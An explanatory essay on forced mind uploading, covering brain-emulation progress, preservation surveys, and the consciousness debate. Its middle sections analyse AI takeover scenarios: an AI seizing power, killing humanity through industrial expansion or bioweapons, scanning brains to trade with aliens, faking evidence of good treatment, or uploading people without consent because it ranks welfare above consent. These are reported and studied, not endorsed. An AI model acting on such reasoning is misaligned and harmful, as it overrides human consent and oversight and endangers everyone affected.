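# Forced Mind Uploading and the Stakes of Digital Minds at Scale

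## What is mind uploading, and how close is it?

Mind uploading means scanning a person's brain and running a model of it on a computer. The model, called a whole brain emulation, is detailed enough to think, remember and act as the person did. An emulation of a particular person is called an upload, and the biological person it comes from is called the original. Nobody has yet uploaded a human, or even a fly. If the technology is ever developed, it will work as well on people who refused or were never asked as on volunteers.

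*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a technical survey of the field, distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating one. A simulation only has to reproduce the original system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the stored memory or report that there was none.

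### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers would first record which neurons fire in the living brain, when, and in response to what. They would need these recordings later to set the model's parameters and check its predictions. Hospital brain scanners (fMRI) and electrodes on the scalp (EEG) cover the whole brain but cannot pick out single neurons. To record single neurons, researchers have to insert electrodes into the tissue or point microscopes at cells that glow when active. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain.

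Technicians next preserve the brain by pumping aldehydes through its blood vessels, which locks its proteins in place. They then cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of every neuron and synapse (a junction through which neurons signal to each other).

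A wiring diagram is still far from a working brain. As Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong each one is, how long its signal takes or how the receiving cell responds. Researchers have to infer these properties from the images, from chemical labels on the tissue or from recordings of living cells. Zanichelli and colleagues call this inference from structure to function an unsolved problem. No one knows how much detail is enough, either. Hormones, glia (non-neuronal cells) and individual proteins might all matter, or most of them might not.

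Once the parameters are set, the model can run. Researchers connect it to a simulated or robotic body in some environment, because a brain with no senses or muscles gives them little to compare with the living animal. Signals from the environment drive the model's sensory neurons, its motor neurons move the body, and the movement changes the signals the model receives next. A faithful emulation would also have to rewire itself as it learned, as a brain does.

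### Routes to an upload, and ways to force one

The procedure above is a destructive scan, meaning that it destroys the brain it records. Every synapse-level map so far has come from dead tissue. A non-destructive scan would leave the original alive beside the upload, but no existing instrument can read a whole human brain in nearly enough detail. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep cell-by-cell recording of whole mammalian brains extremely hard for the foreseeable future. A third proposal, gradual replacement, would swap neurons a few at a time for artificial parts that do the same job, until nothing biological remained. For a whole brain, this is still a thought experiment.

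Forced uploading means making an upload of someone who has not given free and informed consent. That covers at least four quite different situations:

- A person says no, and a state or an AI system scans them anyway. If the scan is destructive, it kills someone who refused, whatever one thinks of the upload it leaves behind.
- Someone copies a person who never finds out. The original may go on living with no idea that the upload exists.
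- The person cannot answer. They are in a coma, or an infant, or have advanced dementia, or died years ago and left a preserved brain and no instructions about uploading.
- The person says yes, but only under threat, or after somebody has hidden the alternatives from them or worn them down. From outside, this looks like consent.

Current methods make some of these cases more likely than others. Secretly copying a living person would take a non-destructive scan, which nobody knows how to do. The cases of the refuser, the silent patient and the pressured volunteer would need only a destructive scan, if destructive scanning can ever be made to work on people.

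### Maps and models so far

Progress runs roughly in order of brain size. The table mostly follows the count that Zanichelli and colleagues made in late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | about ten complete maps, the first from 1986 | parts of the nervous system in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, checking under way | mostly single circuits |
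| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, around a millionth of the brain | human-sized, with guessed wiring |

Most of the excitement is about the fruit fly. In 2024, a large consortium finished the wiring diagram of an adult female's brain, which Mineault estimates took 33 person-years of manual checking. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. The Janelia research campus made the map with Google and other partners. It contains more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello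 di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, a team centred on the University of California, Berkeley, turned the female map into a running model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). All 127,400 neurons in the model work the same way. Each has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level. When neuron $j$ fires, the voltage of neuron $i$ shifts by $W \times A_{ij}$, where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, counted as positive if $j$ excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. When the voltage of $i$ crosses a threshold, $i$ fires and resets. $W$ is the same for every synapse and is the only number the team was free to set. Everything else came from the map or from earlier work on flies.

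When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, which is good evidence that the result depended on the wiring. They then stimulated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model correctly predicted whether the proboscis would move for 101 of them. That score somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because only 14 types moved the proboscis in living flies, so predicting no movement every time would have been right for 92. The model identified 10 of those 14 with one false alarm, which is still striking for such a crude model.

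The model's errors show what a wiring diagram lacks. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so a neuron that works by quieting others can do nothing on its own. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model missed one cell type. Another cell type it missed seems to depend on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

Simulating an animal can remain difficult long after its wiring has been mapped. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's wiring for forty years, but a leading model from 2024 covers only 136 of its neurons and one kind of movement, a zigzag crawl.

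### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean off dust, and eats. Its chief executive then said the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The company joined the Berkeley brain model to an existing virtual fly body. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body (a real fly has more than a thousand) and passes the result to controllers that can already make the body walk like a fly. The body moves and the loop repeats. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron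 should affect the body. They call the visual system's activity "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does, and they acknowledge that learning, hunger and other internal states are largely missing.

Specialists objected that a viewer could not tell from the video whether the brain model was any good. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body was so well trained that it could behave like a fly even with a random number generator in place of the brain. To show that its model emulated a fly's brain, Eon would have had to compare the model's neural firing with that of a living fly, for instance in the ring of neurons that serves as the insect's compass. The foundation, which works on brain emulation itself, adds that an upload should carry the memories of one individual, which a model with no learning in it cannot do.

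Joining brain and body in a closed loop is still useful engineering. The male fly map fills one of the gaps because it includes the nerve cord through which a fly's brain controls its legs. Within days of its release, hobbyists had connected it to video games. Mineault reviewed these demonstrations and reached the same conclusion as Eon's critics. In most of them, added, trainable software does the playing, and the fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned only one track.

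### Human scale

A model with as many neurons as a human brain already exists. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors at Fudan University in Shanghai. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* dates the work to 2024. Simulating one second of brain activity took between 65 and 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fired.

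The wiring, however, was a guess. The team took MRI scans of one of the authors, divided the brain into about 24,000 small blocks, and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a scan that tracks water moving along nerve fibres to estimate the odds that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another. A block in the cortex holds some 800,000 neurons, and the model connects them using general statistics, not the author's own wiring. Lu and colleagues tuned the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signal matched the author's at rest with a correlation of 0.93, which measures how well they could fit the data. When the author rated pictures and the team fed the model only the activity of the visual input region, the average correlation across the brain dropped to 0.53. The team also notes that the model omits signal delays, most receptor types, and any change in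 the synapses through learning. The Fudan run shows that existing machines can update this many simple neurons, if slowly, but nothing in the model stores the author's memories.

Getting the real wiring is largely a matter of money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original worm map cost about $16,500 in today's dollars, against roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. For the mouse, Asimov Press cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging, a further $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing, and up to 17 years. The essay, by a leader of the *State of Brain Emulation* project, now puts the whole job at about $100 million and five years. It credits three advances:

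- a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it
- protein "barcodes" that make each neuron glow in its own colour
- a Google program that checks tracing automatically

That forecast deserves some caution, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Spread over 70 million neurons, $100 million comes to about $1.40 per neuron, roughly one-seventieth of the cost per neuron in the zebrafish work. At the same rate, a human brain would cost about $120 billion. Its images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes) before compression.

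### Would a preserved brain hold enough?

All of this assumes that a dead, fixed brain still contains the person's memories. Decent evidence suggests that long-term memory does not need continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that these patients keep their memories and personality largely intact. Whatever they keep must therefore be stored in the brain's structure. It is much less clear which parts of the structure store it, and whether existing methods preserve those parts.

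For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions, with aldehydes and then antifreeze chemicals that let it cool to a glassy state without forming ice. The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that such a brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate for a full emulation that reproduced the animal's memory behaviour was 40 per cent if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from that same animal while it was alive.

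The median estimate of the odds of decoding a memory was about 41 per cent, but few respondents gave a figure near that. Most answers clustered around 10 or 75 per cent. Response rates were low, at 12 per cent among memory specialists and 7 per cent among the rest. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation (biostasis is another word for this kind of preservation).

Doctors are more doubtful. The same team surveyed 334 American physicians for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). The physicians' median estimate of the chance that ideal preservation keeps enough for eventual revival was 25.5 per cent. About 28 per cent found revival plausible and 47 per cent found it implausible.

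Ideal conditions are also rare. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* describes a pig study by the preservation company Nectome, which concluded that technicians must begin washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping. Few natural deaths allow for that. A good scan is therefore more likely when someone controls the time and place of death, which is one reason preservation companies take an interest in assisted dying. Uncomfortably, someone forcing an upload could also have that control. Several hundred people worldwide are already in storage. They chose preservation, but they can no longer say what they would accept from whoever removes them from storage.

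### What AI could speed up, and what it could not skip

Forecasts for brain emulation differ by decades. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish larva and "a few decades" for a human. These optimists are not independent of one another, since an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report with Philip Shiu, who built the Berkeley model and now works at Eon. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave median dates of 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human, with a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075. The survey dates from autumn 2024, so its respondents had not seen later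 progress in AI. A few sceptics reject all these forecasts. Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* puts the chance at "basically zero", chiefly on the philosophical ground that a model of a mind is not a mind.

AI has already transformed brain mapping. According to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, one AI model smoothed over the gaps between blocks of the male fly's tissue and another followed each neuron through the volume. Human checking made up more than nine-tenths of the Wellcome cost estimate for the mouse, so a system that needed no checking would remove most of that cost. More capable AI could plausibly also design better microscopes and search thousands of candidate neuron models for those that fit the data.

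Emulating a brain would require data from living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one attempt to predict the activity of worm neurons with a model trained on recordings from 284 worms. They calculate that extending its forecasts from about 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Better methods might lower that number, but researchers would still have to stimulate neurons in living animals and record the responses under a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning in small animals how brain structure determines function, then applying that rule to brains too large to record. Researchers would still need to check the rule against living mammalian tissue.

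The shortage is worse for humans, because researchers record from single neurons only in patients already undergoing treatment, and in tiny patches of the brain. These limits are partly physical and partly ethical, and an actor willing to upload people by force might ignore the ethical limits.

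## Why would a powerful system upload people without asking?

Anyone who uploaded people by force would need a reason to go to the trouble. There are at least five candidates:

- An AI that has seized power cares about people very slightly, and uploads are the cheapest way to keep them.
- An AI stores brain scans in case another civilisation will pay for them.
- People are about to die, and scanning them looks like a rescue.
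- Whoever is in charge believes that total welfare matters more than consent.
- A state or a company wants skilled workers it can copy.

The first two reasons come from a long debate among AI safety researchers about whether an AI that took over the world would kill everyone. Much less has been published about the other three.

### The price of keeping people alive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers how many people would die if AIs that defied their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He assumes that an AI with no reason to keep humans alive would kill them, most likely as a side effect of industry that spread until it boiled the oceans or took the planet apart for material. Whether people survive therefore depends on how much the AI would have to give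 up to keep them alive, and on whether it has any reason to do so.

Keeping people biologically alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying it. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wants as much matter and energy as possible loses a little for every day it waits. Greenblatt thinks that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth intact and building in space would delay it by under three years, and probably under one. Because galaxies stay within reach for billions of years, he estimates that even sparing the Earth would lose the AI less than a billionth of its eventual resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

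The upload figure looks too low. If a year's delay loses a billionth, a trillionth allows a delay of about nine hours, which is not long to collect and scan eight billion people. In the comments, Greenblatt himself says that the main loss from uploading comes from the delay while the AI rounds people up and scans them before they die, and that this delay seems comparable to the one for shelters. If so, an AI would save very little by uploading people instead of sheltering them.

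### From costs to a death toll

Greenblatt sees two ways an AI could have a small reason to spend resources on people. It might care about them a little itself, or someone else might care and offer the AI something in return. That could be an alien civilisation the AI expects to meet, or someone it will never meet, through what decision theorists call acausal trade. In such a trade, two parties who cannot communicate each do the other a favour because each predicts that the other will reason the same way. Very tentatively, Greenblatt attributes 60 per cent of his hope to trade and 40 per cent to the AI's own preferences.

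He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive of one kind or the other. The motive could still fail. The AI might be so impatient that a month matters a great deal to it, or it might be racing rival AIs. It might also never get round to the job, as human organisations rarely get round to tiny, cheap priorities. Greenblatt puts the chance of failure at about 20 per cent, which leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 per cent, that a small motive exists and is enough. He then improves the odds slightly, because the AI might care a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. After all this, a 25 per cent chance remains that expansion kills a large share of humanity. He adds the other ways people could die, always assuming that AIs have taken over:

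| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share die; about 30% of people on average |
| An AI that wants people dead, or wants to do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already caused extinction | 5% | about 25% of people on average |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people on average |

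The last row combines extinction in a quarter of cases with the death of about 35 per cent of people in the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5). Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would not accept it even on reflection, and he doubts that a stricter rule would change the totals much.

This estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. If we use 40 per cent instead, the same steps give a chance of about two in three that expansion kills a large share of humanity. Greenblatt has since become more pessimistic, and in the comments he puts the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, at perhaps 35 per cent.

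### Would an AI care at all?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that an AI indifferent to humanity would kill everyone. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades. He points out that the AI could burn plants and animals for energy to expand faster. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze anyway. Soares sees no reason for the AI to mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone, as a common reply suggests, when it could use both.

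People would also be a danger to the AI, since a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. He also doesn't expect people to survive by being useful, because the AI would have no more use for a person once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner or a drone that works without pay.

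Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that the argument needs numbers. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A powerful AI would need less than that to guard against human sabotage. With so little at stake, even a faint preference for or against humans would determine what happened to them.

Human societies devote far more than a trillionth of their resources to things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI had no such weak preferences. He still thought an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions, mainly because AIs at war with each other might be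 unable to spare a few days, a weak AI might have to kill to win, or an AI might want the Earth in particular for something else.

Soares was arguing only about an indifferent AI, so he and Christiano mainly disagree about whether AIs would be indifferent. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something *like* humans, but he expects such an AI to build an optimised imitation and let the real humans die. He did concede to Christiano that people might survive in a sense, because an AI might plausibly save their brain states and sell them to aliens.

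Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky give such possibilities little weight. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call survival scenarios niche and the death of everyone overwhelmingly more likely. They compare the situation to seeing a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might find a cure that leaves the friend merely paralysed, but they argue that this is no reason to stay quiet.

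A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that an AI could prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still devote no resources to keeping them. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe may be an entire galaxy, and the AI may always prefer to use that galaxy for something other than keeping humans.

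Greenblatt answered that he meant another kind of caring, in which an agent gives up a small share of what it has, however rich it turns out to be. He said people often behave this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agreed that this fits humans but thought it a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success.

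Neither of them has evidence from AIs remotely as powerful as the ones they are discussing. An AI could spare people while giving up little, but we can infer little from that about whether it would want to.

A faint preference could also lead to a bad outcome. The same commenter imagined AIs that remake the Earth to be beautiful, law-abiding, or full of rewarding work for a personal assistant, and lose its people in the process.

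### Brain scans as trade goods

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons that have already spread silently, and its drones hunt down the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival". With current methods, the robots would have only minutes after death to start on each body.

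Another commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that uploads would be ideal to sell to aliens for revival, because the AI must decide what to do with humanity before it knows whether aliens exist or what they would pay for. It could sell uploads to aliens who sympathise with humans, and also to those who merely want specimens for a zoo. If a buyer wanted the whole solar system, the AI could rebuild it. Some buyers might prefer people frozen at the moment of takeover to descendants who had spent millions of years in a shelter.

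Greenblatt gives a 75 per cent chance that trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. One sceptic in the thread would put the chance that trade saves people from something like death below 1 per cent, if not for the possibility of having misunderstood the whole situation. The wait for aliens to trade with could also be long, since *AI 2027* expects none within about fifty million light years.

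*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives reputation as another reason to keep people. An AI that expects to meet other civilisations might want to show that it can be trusted with weaker beings, and it cannot undo an extinction. If it considers only what its actions cause, it will spare people only when it expects to benefit. It has a stronger reason if it assumes that similar AIs elsewhere will choose as it does, because it would like them to be cooperative too. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes strengthening the incentive by asking aliens, in a message sent into space, to favour AIs that have treated their creators well.

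Reputation is a poor reason to upload anyone, though. A gesture that takes little effort proves little, and few gestures take less effort than keeping a store of brain scans. The essay on progenitors also acknowledges that an AI might find it easier to kill everyone and fake the evidence. Living people who were visibly flourishing would be better evidence, if visitors could check it.

### Why not leave people alone?

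A stored scan does not think or feel anything. One of Greenblatt's commenters expected an AI to leave its uploads switched off until a buyer appeared, which would amount to death for most of them. Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever restarts is dead, but he thinks running some of them would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. Soares thinks every plausible future for humanity after such a takeover involves something he would call death outright, whatever exotic afterlife might follow. Another commenter suspected that many religious people would rather die than live as uploads in an alien zoo.

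Greenblatt's main answer to the storage scenario is that an AI willing to store people could keep them alive with a similar upfront delay and few extra resources. After a few decades, giving humanity a whole star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the galaxies' resources. He also expects that an AI that cared about people at all would care partly about what they wanted, and most people want to stay in their bodies.

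This is a good argument against expecting forced uploads from an AI that is mildly kind and in no hurry. Such an AI would have to value people enough to scan them but not enough to shelter them or ask them. The argument is weaker if the AI sees living people as a threat, because it could then kill them and scan the bodies, as in *AI 2027*. That would remove the threat and still give it scans to trade. The argument is also weaker if the AI thinks an upload would have a better life than a person in a shelter.

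### Rescue, and welfare over consent

Rescue is the most sympathetic motive. A system might upload an unconscious patient who has minutes to live and has never said anything about uploading, because a scan is the only thing left to try. It would be assuming that the upload would continue the patient's life and that nothing gentler would work. Greenblatt thinks a natural rule for a decent AI would be not to upload people who regard it as death unless there are no better options.

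After a takeover, the AI offering rescue would also have caused the danger. An AI that boils the oceans can claim to save people by scanning them first, but it could have built shelters or waited. One commenter imagined it offering people a choice between death, a modest biological life and an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. Most people might choose the upload after some thought, but the commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". An AI could also interpret "about to die" very broadly. Without some drastic advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die, so a sufficiently determined rescuer could justify scanning them all.

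A system that ranks total welfare above consent could upload people without asking even if there were no emergency. It would have to believe that uploads can be well or badly off, that the same resources support far more welfare in digital form, and that enough extra welfare outweighs a refusal. The second belief has some support if digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into welfare much more efficiently than humans do.

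In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, the nearest thing to a defence of forced uploading came from a commenter who wrote that if humans met a weaker alien species, they might upload its members whatever they preferred "due to the sheer benefits", because the same matter could then support vastly more minds. Another commenter suspected that, on reflection, they would prefer a universe without biological humans, and called the thought "kind of heretical". Neither proposed scanning unwilling people now. Most people who discuss uploading reject force, and compulsory uploading has few if any defenders, though critics sometimes accuse enthusiasts of wanting to upload everyone. This is only partly reassuring, because a single AI with enough power could impose uploading without persuading anybody.

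### Workers who can be copied

An employer who could upload one excellent engineer could run a thousand copies. A government might want to do the same with a codebreaker or a weapons designer, and might not accept a refusal. This motive doesn't depend on alien buyers or an unusual moral theory. It does depend on emulations that work well and cost little to run, and on some way to make an unwilling copy do its job. The Fudan simulation fell short of the first requirement because it ran far slower than a living brain and contained nobody's memories.

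AI will also probably be able to do the work of uploaded people before uploading is possible. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a government already has 400,000 copies of an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and thinks 75 times as fast as a person. Uploading comes up only in a footnote, where the questions the government will have to settle include whether people may upload themselves and make as many copies as they like. With so many capable AIs available, few employers would need to upload an engineer by force. They might still want a particular person, for what that person knows or because they trust a familiar human mind more than an AI.

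## Would an upload be conscious, and would it matter morally?

An employer who copies an engineer only needs the copy to do good work, but uploading a dying patient to rescue them fails if the upload feels nothing. An AI's plan to make people happier by uploading them would fail for the same reason. The rescue and the AI's plan both depend on uploads being conscious or, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, on there being something it is like to be one, as there is something it is like to have a toothache but presumably not to be a stone.

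No instrument detects consciousness, so any judgement about whether an upload would be conscious rests largely on philosophical argument. Functionalists think a system is conscious because of what its parts do and how they affect one another. If they are right, a good enough emulation will be conscious whatever it runs on. On a biological view, consciousness depends on properties of living matter that a program lacks, so an upload would be a very detailed model with no experiences.

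### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for functionalism about uploads comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014). Chalmers imagines replacing one neuron in a conscious person's brain with an artificial part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. He then replaces the other neurons, and anything else in the brain that turns out to matter, in the same way until nothing biological is left. Each new part affects its neighbours just as the old one did, so the person behaves exactly as before. If they used to say they were conscious, they still say so.

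Chalmers sees three things that could happen to the person's consciousness along the way:

- **It vanishes all at once.** Some single replacement would then separate a full inner life from none. Chalmers imagines replacing that part in ten or more smaller steps and asks the question again. Either consciousness fades over those steps, or one still smaller part makes all the difference. In the end, a whole inner life would have to depend on one neuron or a piece of one, which he finds extremely unlikely.
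- **It fades.** Somewhere in the middle there would be a person who had lost part of their experience, and perhaps saw only in black and white. That person would still sort red socks from green ones and would believe that nothing had changed. They would be conscious but badly wrong about their own experience, with no sign of confusion. Chalmers finds this implausible too.
- **It stays.** This is the only option left, so the fully artificial brain is conscious.

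Chalmers concludes that any two systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states. A simulated computer is a computer because computing depends only on causal organisation, and Chalmers thinks the same is true of consciousness. Wetness, by contrast, depends on water, so a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

Some critics say that Chalmers's argument begs the question, since anyone who thinks that neurons themselves matter will expect experience to change as the neurons are replaced. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* defends Chalmers on this point. He describes a case, asks what seems plausible about it, and shows that the biological view predicts something very strange, rather than simply asserting that the material is irrelevant. People do often miss changes in what they see, but mostly when they are attending to something else,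 and Chalmers's patient can attend as closely as they like. The philosopher Ned Block, who argued in print that the argument begs the question, has since changed his mind about that.

The argument still depends on a judgement of plausibility, since someone can accept that the patient is deluded, rather than accept that a computer is conscious, without contradicting themselves.

### Are the parts really the same?

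Chalmers openly assumes that artificial parts can do everything the originals did. He accepts that no program could do this if neurons do something a computer cannot calculate.

Jaeger thinks this assumption begs the question (*The Cyborg Myth*, 2026, published by Flux as *The myth of mind uploading*). He compares the thought experiment to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one at a time. A plank has a fixed shape and place, so any plank of that shape can replace it, but a neuron grows, maintains itself, responds to hormones and non-neuronal cells, and behaves differently depending on its history. Nobody can list everything a neuron does, so nobody can check that a replacement does all of it. A surgeon would also have to replace the parts of a brain while it was running, whereas shipwrights can work on a ship in dry dock.

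In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that replacing neurons with silicon parts would probably make the brain work differently, and the person behave differently. He draws on the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao. An artificial neuron would have to detect nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes straight through cell membranes, at an unmanageable number of points. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to stop damaging by-products of their metabolism from building up. If replacing neurons changes behaviour, it is no longer odd for consciousness to change with it.

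This is a good objection to applying the argument to any machine that exists. The fly model with its identical neurons and the Fudan simulation with its guessed wiring fall far short of Chalmers's condition, and a hastily made upload might too. But the objection doesn't refute his conditional claim that if a system did have the same organisation, it would have the same experience. The organisation also probably doesn't have to be exactly the same. People stay conscious through fevers, strong coffee and the gradual loss of brain cells, so a replacement that altered the brain less than these do might well be close enough, though nobody knows how much change would be too much.

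Jaeger also argues that no fixed model can, even in principle, cover everything a cell might do, because a cell continually makes the parts that make it, so the rules it follows keep changing. He accepts that computers can still simulate a cell's behaviour. An emulation might then match a brain closely for some time before the two diverged, and it's hard to see why the later divergence would mean that the emulation had felt nothing in the meantime.

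Jaeger also challenges functionalists to prove him wrong by doing the swaps. Successful swaps would not prove him wrong, because both sides expect the patient to wake up and say that everything felt normal.

### Is a simulated brain enough?

The philosopher John Searle thought that even a perfectly accurate emulation of a brain would be only a simulation. A computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything, and he saw no reason to expect more from a simulated brain. He argued that a program only manipulates symbols according to rules, which is not enough to understand what the symbols mean. In his example from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them.

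Searle also considered a version much closer to uploading. In it, the man works the valves on a system of water pipes, in which every junction corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes understood them.

Functionalists usually reply that the whole system could understand Chinese even if the man in the Chinese room doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language though no single neuron in their head does. The comparison with digestion doesn't settle much either. As Seth says, simulating a process is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough for it. Computation is enough for arithmetic but not for digestion, and the two sides disagree about which of these consciousness resembles.

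Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies a more definite answer for ordinary computers. It measures consciousness by how much the parts of a physical system constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. The score depends on the physical machine, not the program it runs. Each transistor in a conventional chip depends directly on only a few others, so the computer scores close to zero whether it is running a spreadsheet or a perfect emulation of someone's brain. The same emulation might score highly on chips with a brain-like physical layout. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* similarly distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which also shares the brain's relevant causal processes.

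A supporter of integrated information theory could accept Chalmers's story while each artificial neuron was a separate device in the patient's head, but not once software on a server replaced the devices. Since the patient's behaviour would not change at that point, the supporter would have to accept that someone could lose all experience while still insisting that they had it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, reject the theory on related grounds. They think a plausible theory should help explain why people believe that they are conscious and talk about it. Integrated information theory allows consciousness to be completely independent of what a system thinks and does.

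Seth's own view, biological naturalism, is that only living things can be conscious. He thinks brains evolved to keep bodies alive. They constantly predict signals from inside the body and act to keep its condition within safe limits, and he suggests that emotions and moods arise from these predictions. Individual cells maintain themselves too, so he sees no clear line in a brain between the living material and a program running on it. Computers don't produce or maintain themselves this way. Seth doesn't claim to have ruled out conscious machines, and he thinks they become more plausible as they become more like brains or living things.

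Seth's critics accept much of the biology but question what it has to do with consciousness. The philosopher Matthias Michel, quoted in the reply to Seth, points out that yeast and sponges also keep themselves alive, and that people go on breathing under general anaesthesia. Seth could answer that life is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. He would still need to show that it is necessary. The fact that every known conscious creature is alive doesn't show this, just as the fact that they all have DNA doesn't show that consciousness requires DNA.

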